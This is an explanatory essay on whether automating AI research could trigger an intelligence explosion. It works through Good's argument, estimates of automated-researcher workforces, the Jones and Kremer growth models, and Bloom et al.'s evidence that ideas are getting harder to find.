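# Can More and Faster Researchers Produce an Intelligence Explosion?

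## What is being claimed, and what does a reader need to know first?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems help with AI research, producing better AI systems that do more of the research and do it faster. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this loop would keep accelerating. Much of the disagreement is about how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, a question economists have long asked about other fields.

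### From Good's machine to a workforce

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), spells out that the process repeats, which Good left implicit. A first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its predecessor. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's passage with a proviso that many later quotations drop, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under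 control". It also includes Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

The word "unquestionably" claims too much. Progress keeps accelerating only if designers improve at least as fast as further improvements become harder to find. Suppose one system makes its successor 10% better, that successor manages a gain of 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Capability would keep rising but never get more than about 21% above where it began. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same objection to Good more generally, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases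 in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Whether anything like this is true of AI research is an empirical question.

The current version of the claim replaces Good's single machine with a workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that as AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems, which enlarge it again. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It concentrates on what other writers call a software intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, with a fixed stock of chips. It does so because software improvements take effect sooner. A company can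 put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Older technologies have feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues think AI differs because, as it takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the research process.

Good's argument needed a machine more capable than any human, but the workforce argument can start from systems that only match human experts, because there would be so many of them. The best-known popular version is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). It forecasts the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, soon working at 10 and then 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner expects them to make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year. Research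 effort would grow roughly a millionfold while progress sped up only tenfold, so even this ambitious forecast assumes that most of the extra effort is wasted.

### How developers build and run a model

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple calculating units. The connections between units have different strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. With text, the model usually has to predict the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with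 narrower examples and with rewards for good outputs, such as correct mathematics or working code.

Running the finished model is called inference. The chips apply the weights to a request and generate the reply token by token. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing power but improves results on hard problems. Agents are models with access to tools, such as a web browser or a computer to run code on, that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.

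Once an AI model is trained, its weights are a file that a company can load onto as many chips as it owns, and every copy starts with all that the original learned. Each new human researcher, by contrast, needs years of education. Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness* that a company can teach and onboard one automated researcher and then make replicas. The size of the research workforce would therefore depend on how much computing power, or compute, is available for inference and how much each copy needs. The copies would also share the original's blind spots, while people with different teachers would have fewer in common.

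AI research is largely experimental, so researchers also need compute to test ideas, and this use matters just as much here. A researcher who suspects that a change to the network will help might train two small models on the same data, one with the change and one without, and compare them. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the test with larger models, because some gains in small models disappear in larger ones. The change goes into the expensive final training run only if it still helps.

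Most of the money goes to this exploration. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 10% of that went to the final training runs of released models. The share was about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to running experiments at various scales, producing artificial training data, and training models that the companies never released.

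Designing and running experiments is only part of AI R&D. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US government database of occupations, divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. These include writing the code for an experiment, choosing which experiment to run next, monitoring a training run, and maintaining a large cluster of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compiled the list because a rising score on a coding test shows progress on only some of these tasks.

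### The estimate of twenty million researchers

How large could the automated workforce be? In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues divide the tokens that one company can generate in a day by the tokens that correspond to one researcher's working day. For the first number they take OpenAI, whose inference compute suffices for about 10¹³ tokens a day, or ten trillion. The second comes from a test of AI research skills on which models wrote 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. The division is short:

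10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That makes 20 million researcher-equivalents, while the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues allow that the number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researcher-equivalents.

Their method follows Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which estimated about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to roughly 300 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a day of human work. One approach starts from the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, and yields 240,000 tokens a day. Another starts from software tasks that take a person an hour, on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, and yields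 800,000 to 8 million a day. Epoch AI also mentions an older method, which divides a company's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain and gives only about 100,000 workers.

The estimate of 20 million depends mostly on the assumption that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's systems. The models in the test wrote 500,000 tokens in a day's run, but they didn't do everything a top researcher does in a day. A system that can may be larger or need to reason for much longer, which would make it more expensive to run. Recent gains from reasoning systems came partly from using more compute on each answer. Falling prices could offset the extra cost. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

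The conclusion would hold even if this assumption were far off. If an expert-level system needed a hundred times as much compute to run, the same chips would still support 200,000 researcher-equivalents, about twenty times the roughly 10,000 people who worked at all the leading AI companies combined when Epoch AI made its estimate. The calculation also simplifies by giving all of OpenAI's inference compute to research and leaving none for paying customers.

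The workforce would also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the growth of the "AI population" at about 25-fold a year. It multiplies a 2.5-fold yearly increase in inference compute by a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given ability. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so inference compute would not grow. The cost of running a model would probably fall more slowly too, because part of the tenfold fall comes from larger training runs.

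### More, faster and better researchers

A company can use the same compute to run more copies of a model, fewer copies at higher speed, or fewer but more capable models, and a headcount of researcher-equivalents doesn't distinguish between these options. *Situational Awareness* gives the example of going from about 5 to about 100 times human speed by running "only" a million copies. Two definitions that Cunningham collects combine greater numbers with higher speed, with AI systems 30 times as numerous as the researchers they replace and each working 30 times as fast. This is nominally a 900-fold increase in research input, the total effort going into research, but 900 times as many researchers at ordinary speed might achieve something quite different.

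Suppose a result depends on ten discoveries, each of which needs the one before. A million extra researchers can search more widely at every step, but they cannot start the tenth until someone has finished the ninth. A serial speed-up, in which each researcher works faster, shortens every step that consists of thinking and writing code. It does not shorten a month-long training run, because the researcher still has to wait for the chips.

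Better researchers can spend less time waiting for experiments because they have research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, which reduces the number of runs a discovery requires. Aschenbrenner describes an intern at a leading AI company who kept proposing experiments, and a senior colleague who told the intern they were unnecessary because the result was already predictable. Chan and colleagues note that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Whether extra research input would make progress accelerate can therefore depend on whether it comes from more, faster or better researchers.

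### Speed-up, acceleration and singularity

People who argue about an intelligence explosion often mean different things by the term. The mildest is a one-time speed-up. If AI tools tripled the pace of research and then stopped improving, six years of progress would take two years.

A stronger claim is self-sustaining acceleration, the term Cunningham and colleagues use when AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. For example, consider algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a model of given performance needs. Each doubling of efficiency would take less time than the last, even if the company added no people or chips. In the standard model, this requires returns to research effort, written *r*, above 1.

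The strongest claim is a singularity, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before (12 months, 9, 6.75 and so on). Infinitely many doublings then fit into 48 months. If instead the second doubling takes 12/2 months, the third 12/3 and so on, the doublings still get shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. Ord argues that modellers have neglected this second kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but has no singularity.

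In this example the second path is ahead of the first from the second doubling to the thirtieth, by which time efficiency has risen a billionfold. So knowing whether a model contains a singularity may help very little in predicting how fast progress would be in the years that matter. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and treats a singularity as a sign that the model must fail at some earlier date.

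The vocabulary obscures these differences. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues mean years of advances in months or less. The two groups could agree on all the facts and still have one call an explosion impossible and the other call it likely. Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that people also use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, others mean faster-than-exponential growth, and others mean AI that builds its successor with no human help.

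Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software intelligence explosion, but Aschenbrenner relies partly on the one-time jump from hundreds of researchers to a hundred million. He thinks a jump that large could produce a lot of progress even if the feedback loop later weakened.

### What could absorb the extra effort

The main obstacles are these:

- Ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so a constant pace of progress takes more and more research effort.
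- Researchers who work at the same time duplicate part of one another's work.
- Someone has to divide, coordinate and recombine the work of millions of researchers, and Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that this could cap progress even after full automation.
- Experiments need compute, and a fixed stock of chips does not grow with the number of researchers.
- Training needs data, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to fall short of even the current pace of progress after 2028.
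- Any task that AI systems cannot do leaves the rest of the process waiting for people.
- Some steps take a long time however many researchers there are, above all training runs, which can last three months or more and so lengthen the generation time, the time that one round of the loop takes.
- Algorithms will at some point reach computational and physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.
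- Governments may restrict the use of automated researchers, even where the technical conditions for an acceleration hold.

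## When does a growing research workforce make progress accelerate?

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (1995) proposed an equation that accounts for both a growing research workforce and two of these obstacles, duplicated work and ideas that become harder to find. He meant it as a correction to the growth models of the time, in which an economy that doubled its researchers would permanently double its rate of technological growth. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this. Writers on AI have since applied the equation to AI systems instead of people.

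### The Jones equation

The equation gives the speed of technological progress:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises in a year. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to fishing in a pond. The comparison stretches to every symbol if A stands for the total catch so far:

- L is the number of researchers, or of people fishing.
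- δ (delta) is how productive one researcher is, or how skilled a typical angler is.
- λ (lambda) is the duplication penalty. Anglers who crowd the same bank get in one another's way. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and twice as many anglers catch twice as many fish an hour. At λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many anglers to double the hourly catch.
- β (beta) is rising difficulty, which is how much harder further proportional gains become as the total grows.

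β describes proportional growth in A, with each doubling taking 2^β times as much work as the last. Suppose a group of anglers has ten fish and keeps catching ten an hour. Its total reaches 20 after one hour, 40 after two more and 80 after another four. Each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so β = 1, even though the fish are no harder to catch than at the start. If the pond runs low and the hourly catch falls, β is above 1. If the hourly catch rises because the anglers learn where the fish are, much as earlier discoveries can make later researchers more productive, β is between 0 and 1. The models that Jones criticised in effect set β to zero, so every doubling took the same amount of work.

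Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is the quantity that matters for an intelligence explosion:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ ÷ A^β

### Why the number of researchers had to grow

If the number of researchers stays fixed, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom keeps rising, so growth slows. With β = 1 and a starting growth rate of 2% a year, technology doubles in 50 years, by which time it is growing at 1% a year. The next doubling takes 100 years and leaves growth at 0.5%. Jones (2022) notes in *The End of Economic Growth?* that living standards would still rise without limit in this case, though ever more slowly. If the population instead fell by 1% a year, and growth began at 1% a year, income per person would level off at about 60 to 90% above its present level.

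The growth rate of technology holds steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at n per cent a year, the growth rate of technology settles at n × λ/β per cent a year. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is 0.5, for example, and the workforce doubles every 20 years, technology doubles every 40 years.

In Jones's account, population growth supplies the extra researchers in the long run. But Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, estimates that it contributed only around 20% of US economic growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from longer education, less misallocation of people and resources, and a rising share of people worldwide who do research. None of these changes can continue forever. For example, the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%.

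### A million years of population growth

The Jones equation takes population growth as given. But for most of history, technology limited how many people could be fed, so better tools and crops allowed the population to grow. This creates a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and the ideas feed still more people. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) looked for evidence of this loop in the historical record. In the simplest version of his model, every person has the same small chance of inventing something, and the population always grows to the limit that technology allows. The population's growth rate should then rise in proportion to its size, making the population grow much faster than exponentially.

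Estimates of world population fit this prediction well until about 1960:

| Year | World population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |

Across the whole series, annual growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The figures before 200 BC are rough because they rest on archaeology and anthropology.

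Kremer's second test compares places instead of dates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. The larger regions presumably began with more people, so their technology should have advanced further by 1500. The ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area exactly. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had agriculture and cities. Mainland Australia came third, with a population of hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out long before. If size made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

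Five regions are still very few, and large ones have other advantages, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's evidence supports any particular exponent less well than it supports the general claim that more people produce more ideas. His estimates of the exponents point to a λ of about 1 or higher, but he advises treating them with caution.

Kremer's model also contains a singularity. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the same pattern and concluded, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about eight billion people alive. Population growth had begun to slow in the 1960s, because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Inventions kept coming, but they no longer led to faster population growth. In AI research, the corresponding step from better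 software to more automated researchers depends instead on how companies use their chips.

### Software that supplies its own researchers

Suppose AI systems can do all of AI research, and a company has a fixed amount of compute, C, on which to run them. Let A now stand for software quality, measured by how much research labour the software gets out of each unit of compute. The research workforce is then:

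L = C · A

If a better algorithm halves the compute that each automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Putting this workforce into the growth equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ · (C · A)^λ ÷ A^β = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now has two effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and it makes the next proportional gain 2^β times as hard. If λ is larger than β, the first effect wins and every doubling comes sooner than the last. This is the same as saying that *r* = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

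Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of progress doubles the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The third doubling takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in 1.5 months, and later doublings come faster still.

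| Papers needed for each doubling, compared with the last | *r* | Successive doubling times (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8, 10.1 |
| 2 times as many | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.5 times as many | 1.71 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6 |

Research gets harder in all three rows, but progress still accelerates as long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, which is a singularity.

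The amount of compute does not affect which row a company is in. With λ = 1, ten times as many chips would make progress ten times as fast at every level of software quality, but progress would still slow down over time if *r* were below 1. Similarly, the estimated 20 million automated researchers would affect how fast progress was at first, but *r* would determine whether it then sped up or slowed down.

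A fast start can produce large gains even if progress then slows. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month and *r* is 0.7. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. With an *r* of 3 and the same start, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Kremer's population loop had an easier condition to meet than the AI research loop. Kremer puts land's share of total output at about a third or less, since even very poor economies produce more than food. Doubling the number of people on the same land therefore reduced output per head by at most about a fifth, so the population could grow at least eightfold before it used up the gain from a doubling of technology. A doubling of software efficiency supports only twice as many automated researchers. On these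 figures, the population loop could accelerate with an *r* of little more than a third, whereas the AI loop needs an *r* above 1. Human history is evidence that such a loop can accelerate for a very long time, but it does not show that AI research would meet the stricter condition.

### Ten times the pace after 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of published estimates for three subfields of AI research. These values give an *r* of about 1.39. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of training. The calculation has four steps:

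1. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the last. The first four take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality must double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 times, or about 8.5 times.
4. Rounded up to nine doublings, the total time is 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

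By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The example starts from today's pace and leaves out any initial speedup from the sudden arrival of millions of automated researchers. If that speedup shortened the first doubling to one month, every later doubling would shorten by the same factor, and the pace would rise another tenfold in just under four months.

A λ of 1.40 is unusual. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher achieves more when there are more of them. Ord's version of the equation limits λ to at most 1, on the grounds that researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Jones allows any value above zero. Kremer cites an argument for high values from the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that a larger population makes each researcher more productive through closer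 intellectual contact and greater specialisation. Kuznets pointed to the concentration of innovation in cities. But a high estimate for AI may arise because compute grew along with the number of researchers, and gains that came from more compute were attributed to researchers.

It is therefore worth repeating the calculation with a lower λ. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, β has to be 0.72, and the tenfold increase takes about 23 months. With a λ of 0.5 it takes 44 months:

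| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until the pace is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% as long | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% as long | 23 months | about 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% as long | 44 months | about 15 million-fold |

All three rows have the same *r* and the same first doubling. They differ because the acceleration depends on λ − β, which equals λ × (1 − 1/*r*). For a given *r*, a heavier duplication penalty weakens the acceleration. An estimate of *r* alone can therefore show whether progress would accelerate, but not how quickly.

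### What the model assumes

The formula L = C · A includes only AI labour, so it applies once AI systems can do every research task. While people still do part of the work, better software enlarges only part of the workforce, so the loop is weaker.

The model also changes only the number of researchers, not their ability. Ord points out that it describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, since the AI systems become cheaper to run without becoming cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Chan and colleagues also consider the case where more efficient training produces more capable systems instead of more of them. The mathematics stays the same if each gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

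Jones thinks that rising quality among human researchers is unlikely to replace rising numbers as a source of long-run growth. Twenty years of education make a person more productive by a fixed amount, and the next generation has to start again. But new AI systems can build directly on the improvements in earlier ones, so leaving out quality may matter more for AI than for people.

In the model, labour is the only input to research, so a million extra researchers speed up progress even without more chips for experiments or new training data. Every improvement in the model also takes effect immediately, whereas real AI systems improve in rounds that take time to complete.

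The last assumption is that λ and β keep the same values at any scale. Economists have tested such equations on fields that grew by a few per cent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that the equations may not hold at the much faster growth of an intelligence explosion. There may also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once, which no constant λ above zero can represent. And *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. For the 17-month result, λ and β have to stay constant while software improves several hundredfold. With a λ of 0.5, they would have to stay constant through a 15-million-fold improvement.

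## Has research become less productive over time?

Economists have measured research productivity in fields from corn breeding to computer chips and found it falling in almost all of them. The main study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). Sceptics cite it as evidence that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, but research productivity can fall steeply even in a field where the returns to research effort, *r*, are far above 1.

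### How to measure research productivity

Research productivity is a field's rate of proportional progress divided by its research input. If 100 researchers improve a product by 5% a year, and a generation later the same rate of improvement takes 200, research productivity has halved.

Bloom and colleagues measure research input mainly through spending. In the 2017 working-paper version of their paper, they divide a field's R&D budget by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of such people the budget could have hired that year, which they call the effective number of researchers. Dividing by income removes the part of a rising budget that only reflects rising pay. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, provided they earn less. Equipment and materials count at their cost. The main results assume no duplication penalty (λ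 = 1).

The measure of progress depends on the field. For chips it is the number of transistors, for crops the yield per acre, and for companies the growth of sales, market value or employment. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues use total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

### From computer chips to the whole economy

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Effective research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed roughly constant, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The estimated fall depends on which R&D spending is included, and ranges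 from 8-fold in a narrow count, which weights each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, to 26-fold in one of the broader counts.

The fall was even steeper for some crops. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while its productivity fell 52-fold, according to a table from the published article reproduced in Bui's slides on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2025). The one exception in the working paper's summary of results is cotton, where research productivity rose by 1.3% a year if research on crop protection is counted along with research on seed.

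In medicine, the productivity of drug research fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life gained from lower death rates and compared them with the number of clinical trials or scientific publications on each disease. Measured against trials, research productivity fell by 7.2% a year for heart disease and 10.1% for breast cancer. For cancer as a whole, it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so in some fields ideas may become easier to find before they get harder to find.

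Case studies might be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded US companies. Among 469 firms they could follow across three decades, effective research rose 3.8-fold, while research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 9.2-fold. About 12% of these firms became more productive at research.

US research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, not only within individual fields. It could have held steady overall while falling in every field, if new kinds of product had kept replacing old ones as they ran out of improvements. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Slower economic growth accounts for less than a factor of two of this fall, and rising effort accounts for the rest.

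To estimate rising difficulty, β, Bloom and colleagues divide the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of output. With λ at 1, *r* is then 1/β:

| Field | Fall in research productivity per year | Years to halve | β | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Firms, by market value | 9.2% | 8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms, by sales | 11.1% | 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
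| Firms, by employment | 14.5% | 5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Cotton (seed research) | 3.4% | 21 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Whole US economy | 5.3% | 13 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybeans (seed research) | 7.3% | 9 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat (seed research) | 6.1% | 11 | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn (seed research) | 9.9% | 7 | 7.2 | 0.14 |

These are the working paper's estimates. The published article puts β for the whole economy at 3.1, which barely changes *r*. Drugs and diseases have no β because their output is measured in number of drugs or years of life, not as a growth rate.

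### Why chips have both a steep fall and a high *r*

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet *r* is more than ten times as high for chips. Both can be true because, when growth is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research input rises. The 18-fold fall therefore measures how much the industry expanded its research, not how much progress that research produced. If density had grown by only 3.5% a year with the same expansion, research productivity would still have fallen 18-fold, but *r* would have been about 0.5.

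To estimate *r*, one has to compare output growth with input growth:

*r* = growth rate of output ÷ growth rate of research input

Chips: 35% ÷ 6.8% ≈ 5

US economy: 1.41% ÷ 5.15% ≈ 0.27

The figures for the economy cover 1948 to 2014 and come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The paper recommends this method only for rough estimates, and the method works best when both quantities grow at steady rates. One advantage is that it does not require a value for λ. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, a λ of ¾ lowers β for the economy from 3.1 to 2.4, but *r* stays at about 0.3.

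If chips had supplied their own researchers, each doubling of density would also have doubled the research workforce. With a β of 0.2, each doubling takes about 15% more work than the last, so twice as many researchers would finish it in 57% of the time. If the first doubling took 24 months, the next three would take about 14, 8 and 4.5 months, and in the model infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. With the economy's β of 3.1, each doubling takes 8.6 times as much work as the last, so a doubled workforce would need more than four times as long.

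The real chip industry had no such loop, because companies still had to hire engineers even as better chips improved the engineers' tools. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research expanded so quickly because chips' many uses made further progress worth the rising cost. That would explain both the high returns and the steep fall in productivity, since a field where extra effort is worthwhile attracts more of it.

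The estimate of 5 for *r* changes with how research spending is counted, but it stays well above 1. It is about 7 with the narrow count, about 4.6 with the broader one, and about 2.6 with only Intel's R&D, which grew much faster than the industry's.

The estimate of *r* may also be too high because the R&D figures leave out advances in materials science and other fields that helped chip designers. Bloom and colleagues note that such help raises measured research productivity, so the true fall may be larger than 18-fold. If the missing inputs grew faster than the measured ones, *r* was below 5. But for *r* to have been below 1, total input would have had to grow by more than 35% a year for over four decades.

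The choice of unit is a more serious difficulty. Measuring progress by how narrow transistors are, instead of how densely they are packed, would halve its growth rate, because halving a transistor's width quadruples the density. The same history would then give an *r* of about 2.6. For a feedback loop, the right unit is one in which doubling output doubles the research workforce. Transistor density meets this condition only if twice as many transistors can run twice as many automated researchers.

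The low *r* for the whole economy does not rule out explosive economic growth either. Economic output can pay for more machines as well as more research, and machines that replace workers would raise output further. In the model in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), low returns to research would block this feedback loop only if production also had strongly diminishing returns, so that doubling all inputs other than ideas raised output by about 60% or less.

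### What counts as an idea?

The most detailed criticism of these findings is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021). Much of it concerns the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea improves a chip by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data show research productivity rising about 64,000-fold. The industry was adding over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the researchers. Equitable Growth's blog post *Must-Read* also finds it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. It argues that because 25 doublings had already made chips 32 million times as dense, it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes many more researchers than the first.

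Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. In their working paper, they suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. That is also the more useful question for a feedback loop. The two descriptions of the chip data are compatible. In Jones's equation, β is 1 if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chip researchers did much better than that, with a β of 0.2, but a constant number of them could not have sustained 35% growth.

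Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition changes between fields. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life gained because life expectancy rises in a straight line, but they use percentages for crop yields, which also rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the unit to match past progress guarantees that output looks constant, so any growth in research input appears as a fall in productivity. In a reply published with the critique, Bloom and colleagues say that straight-line progress strengthens their conclusion, because if even that takes exponentially growing effort, exponential progress must be harder still.

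This dispute affects what one can say about "ideas" in the everyday sense of the word. It matters less for *r*, as long as the output could supply more researchers, which years of life and bushels of corn could not do directly.

### How reliable are the data?

For chips, Guzey and colleagues show how four assumptions could together reverse the result. Leaving out R&D unrelated to semiconductors reduces the 18-fold rise in research to 8-fold, an adjustment that Bloom and colleagues made themselves. If only half of the remaining research concerned transistor density, the rise is 4-fold. If the average researcher also became a quarter as productive because the best engineers left for software companies, effective research did not rise. And if older, more bureaucratic firms also make research twice as hard, ideas have become twice as easy to find.

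Guzey and colleagues aim to show how much the estimate depends on what it leaves out. They do not believe that the true research input stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues ask in reply whether anyone really thinks that the quality-adjusted number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. The first three of these corrections would strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion, because if research input grew more slowly than the data suggest, *r* for chips was even higher than 5.

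The blog Nintil suggests that some companies may have become worse at research. Intel's research productivity fell 347-fold. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's R&D in 1971, so much of this fall reflects its growth from a tiny start.

The evidence for the economy as a whole is weaker. Guzey and colleagues argue that total factor productivity is a very poor measure of innovation. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy it was higher in 1970 than in 2019, even though income per person doubled over that period. Recessions and badly allocated resources can lower total factor productivity even while technology advances, and free services such as Wikipedia barely affect it.

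If the statistics miss a lot of innovation, the true *r* for the economy is above 0.3. But the error would have to be very large for the true *r* to be 1. Technology would have had to improve by about 5% a year between 1948 and 2014, or roughly 30-fold in total, while measured productivity rose about 2.5-fold.

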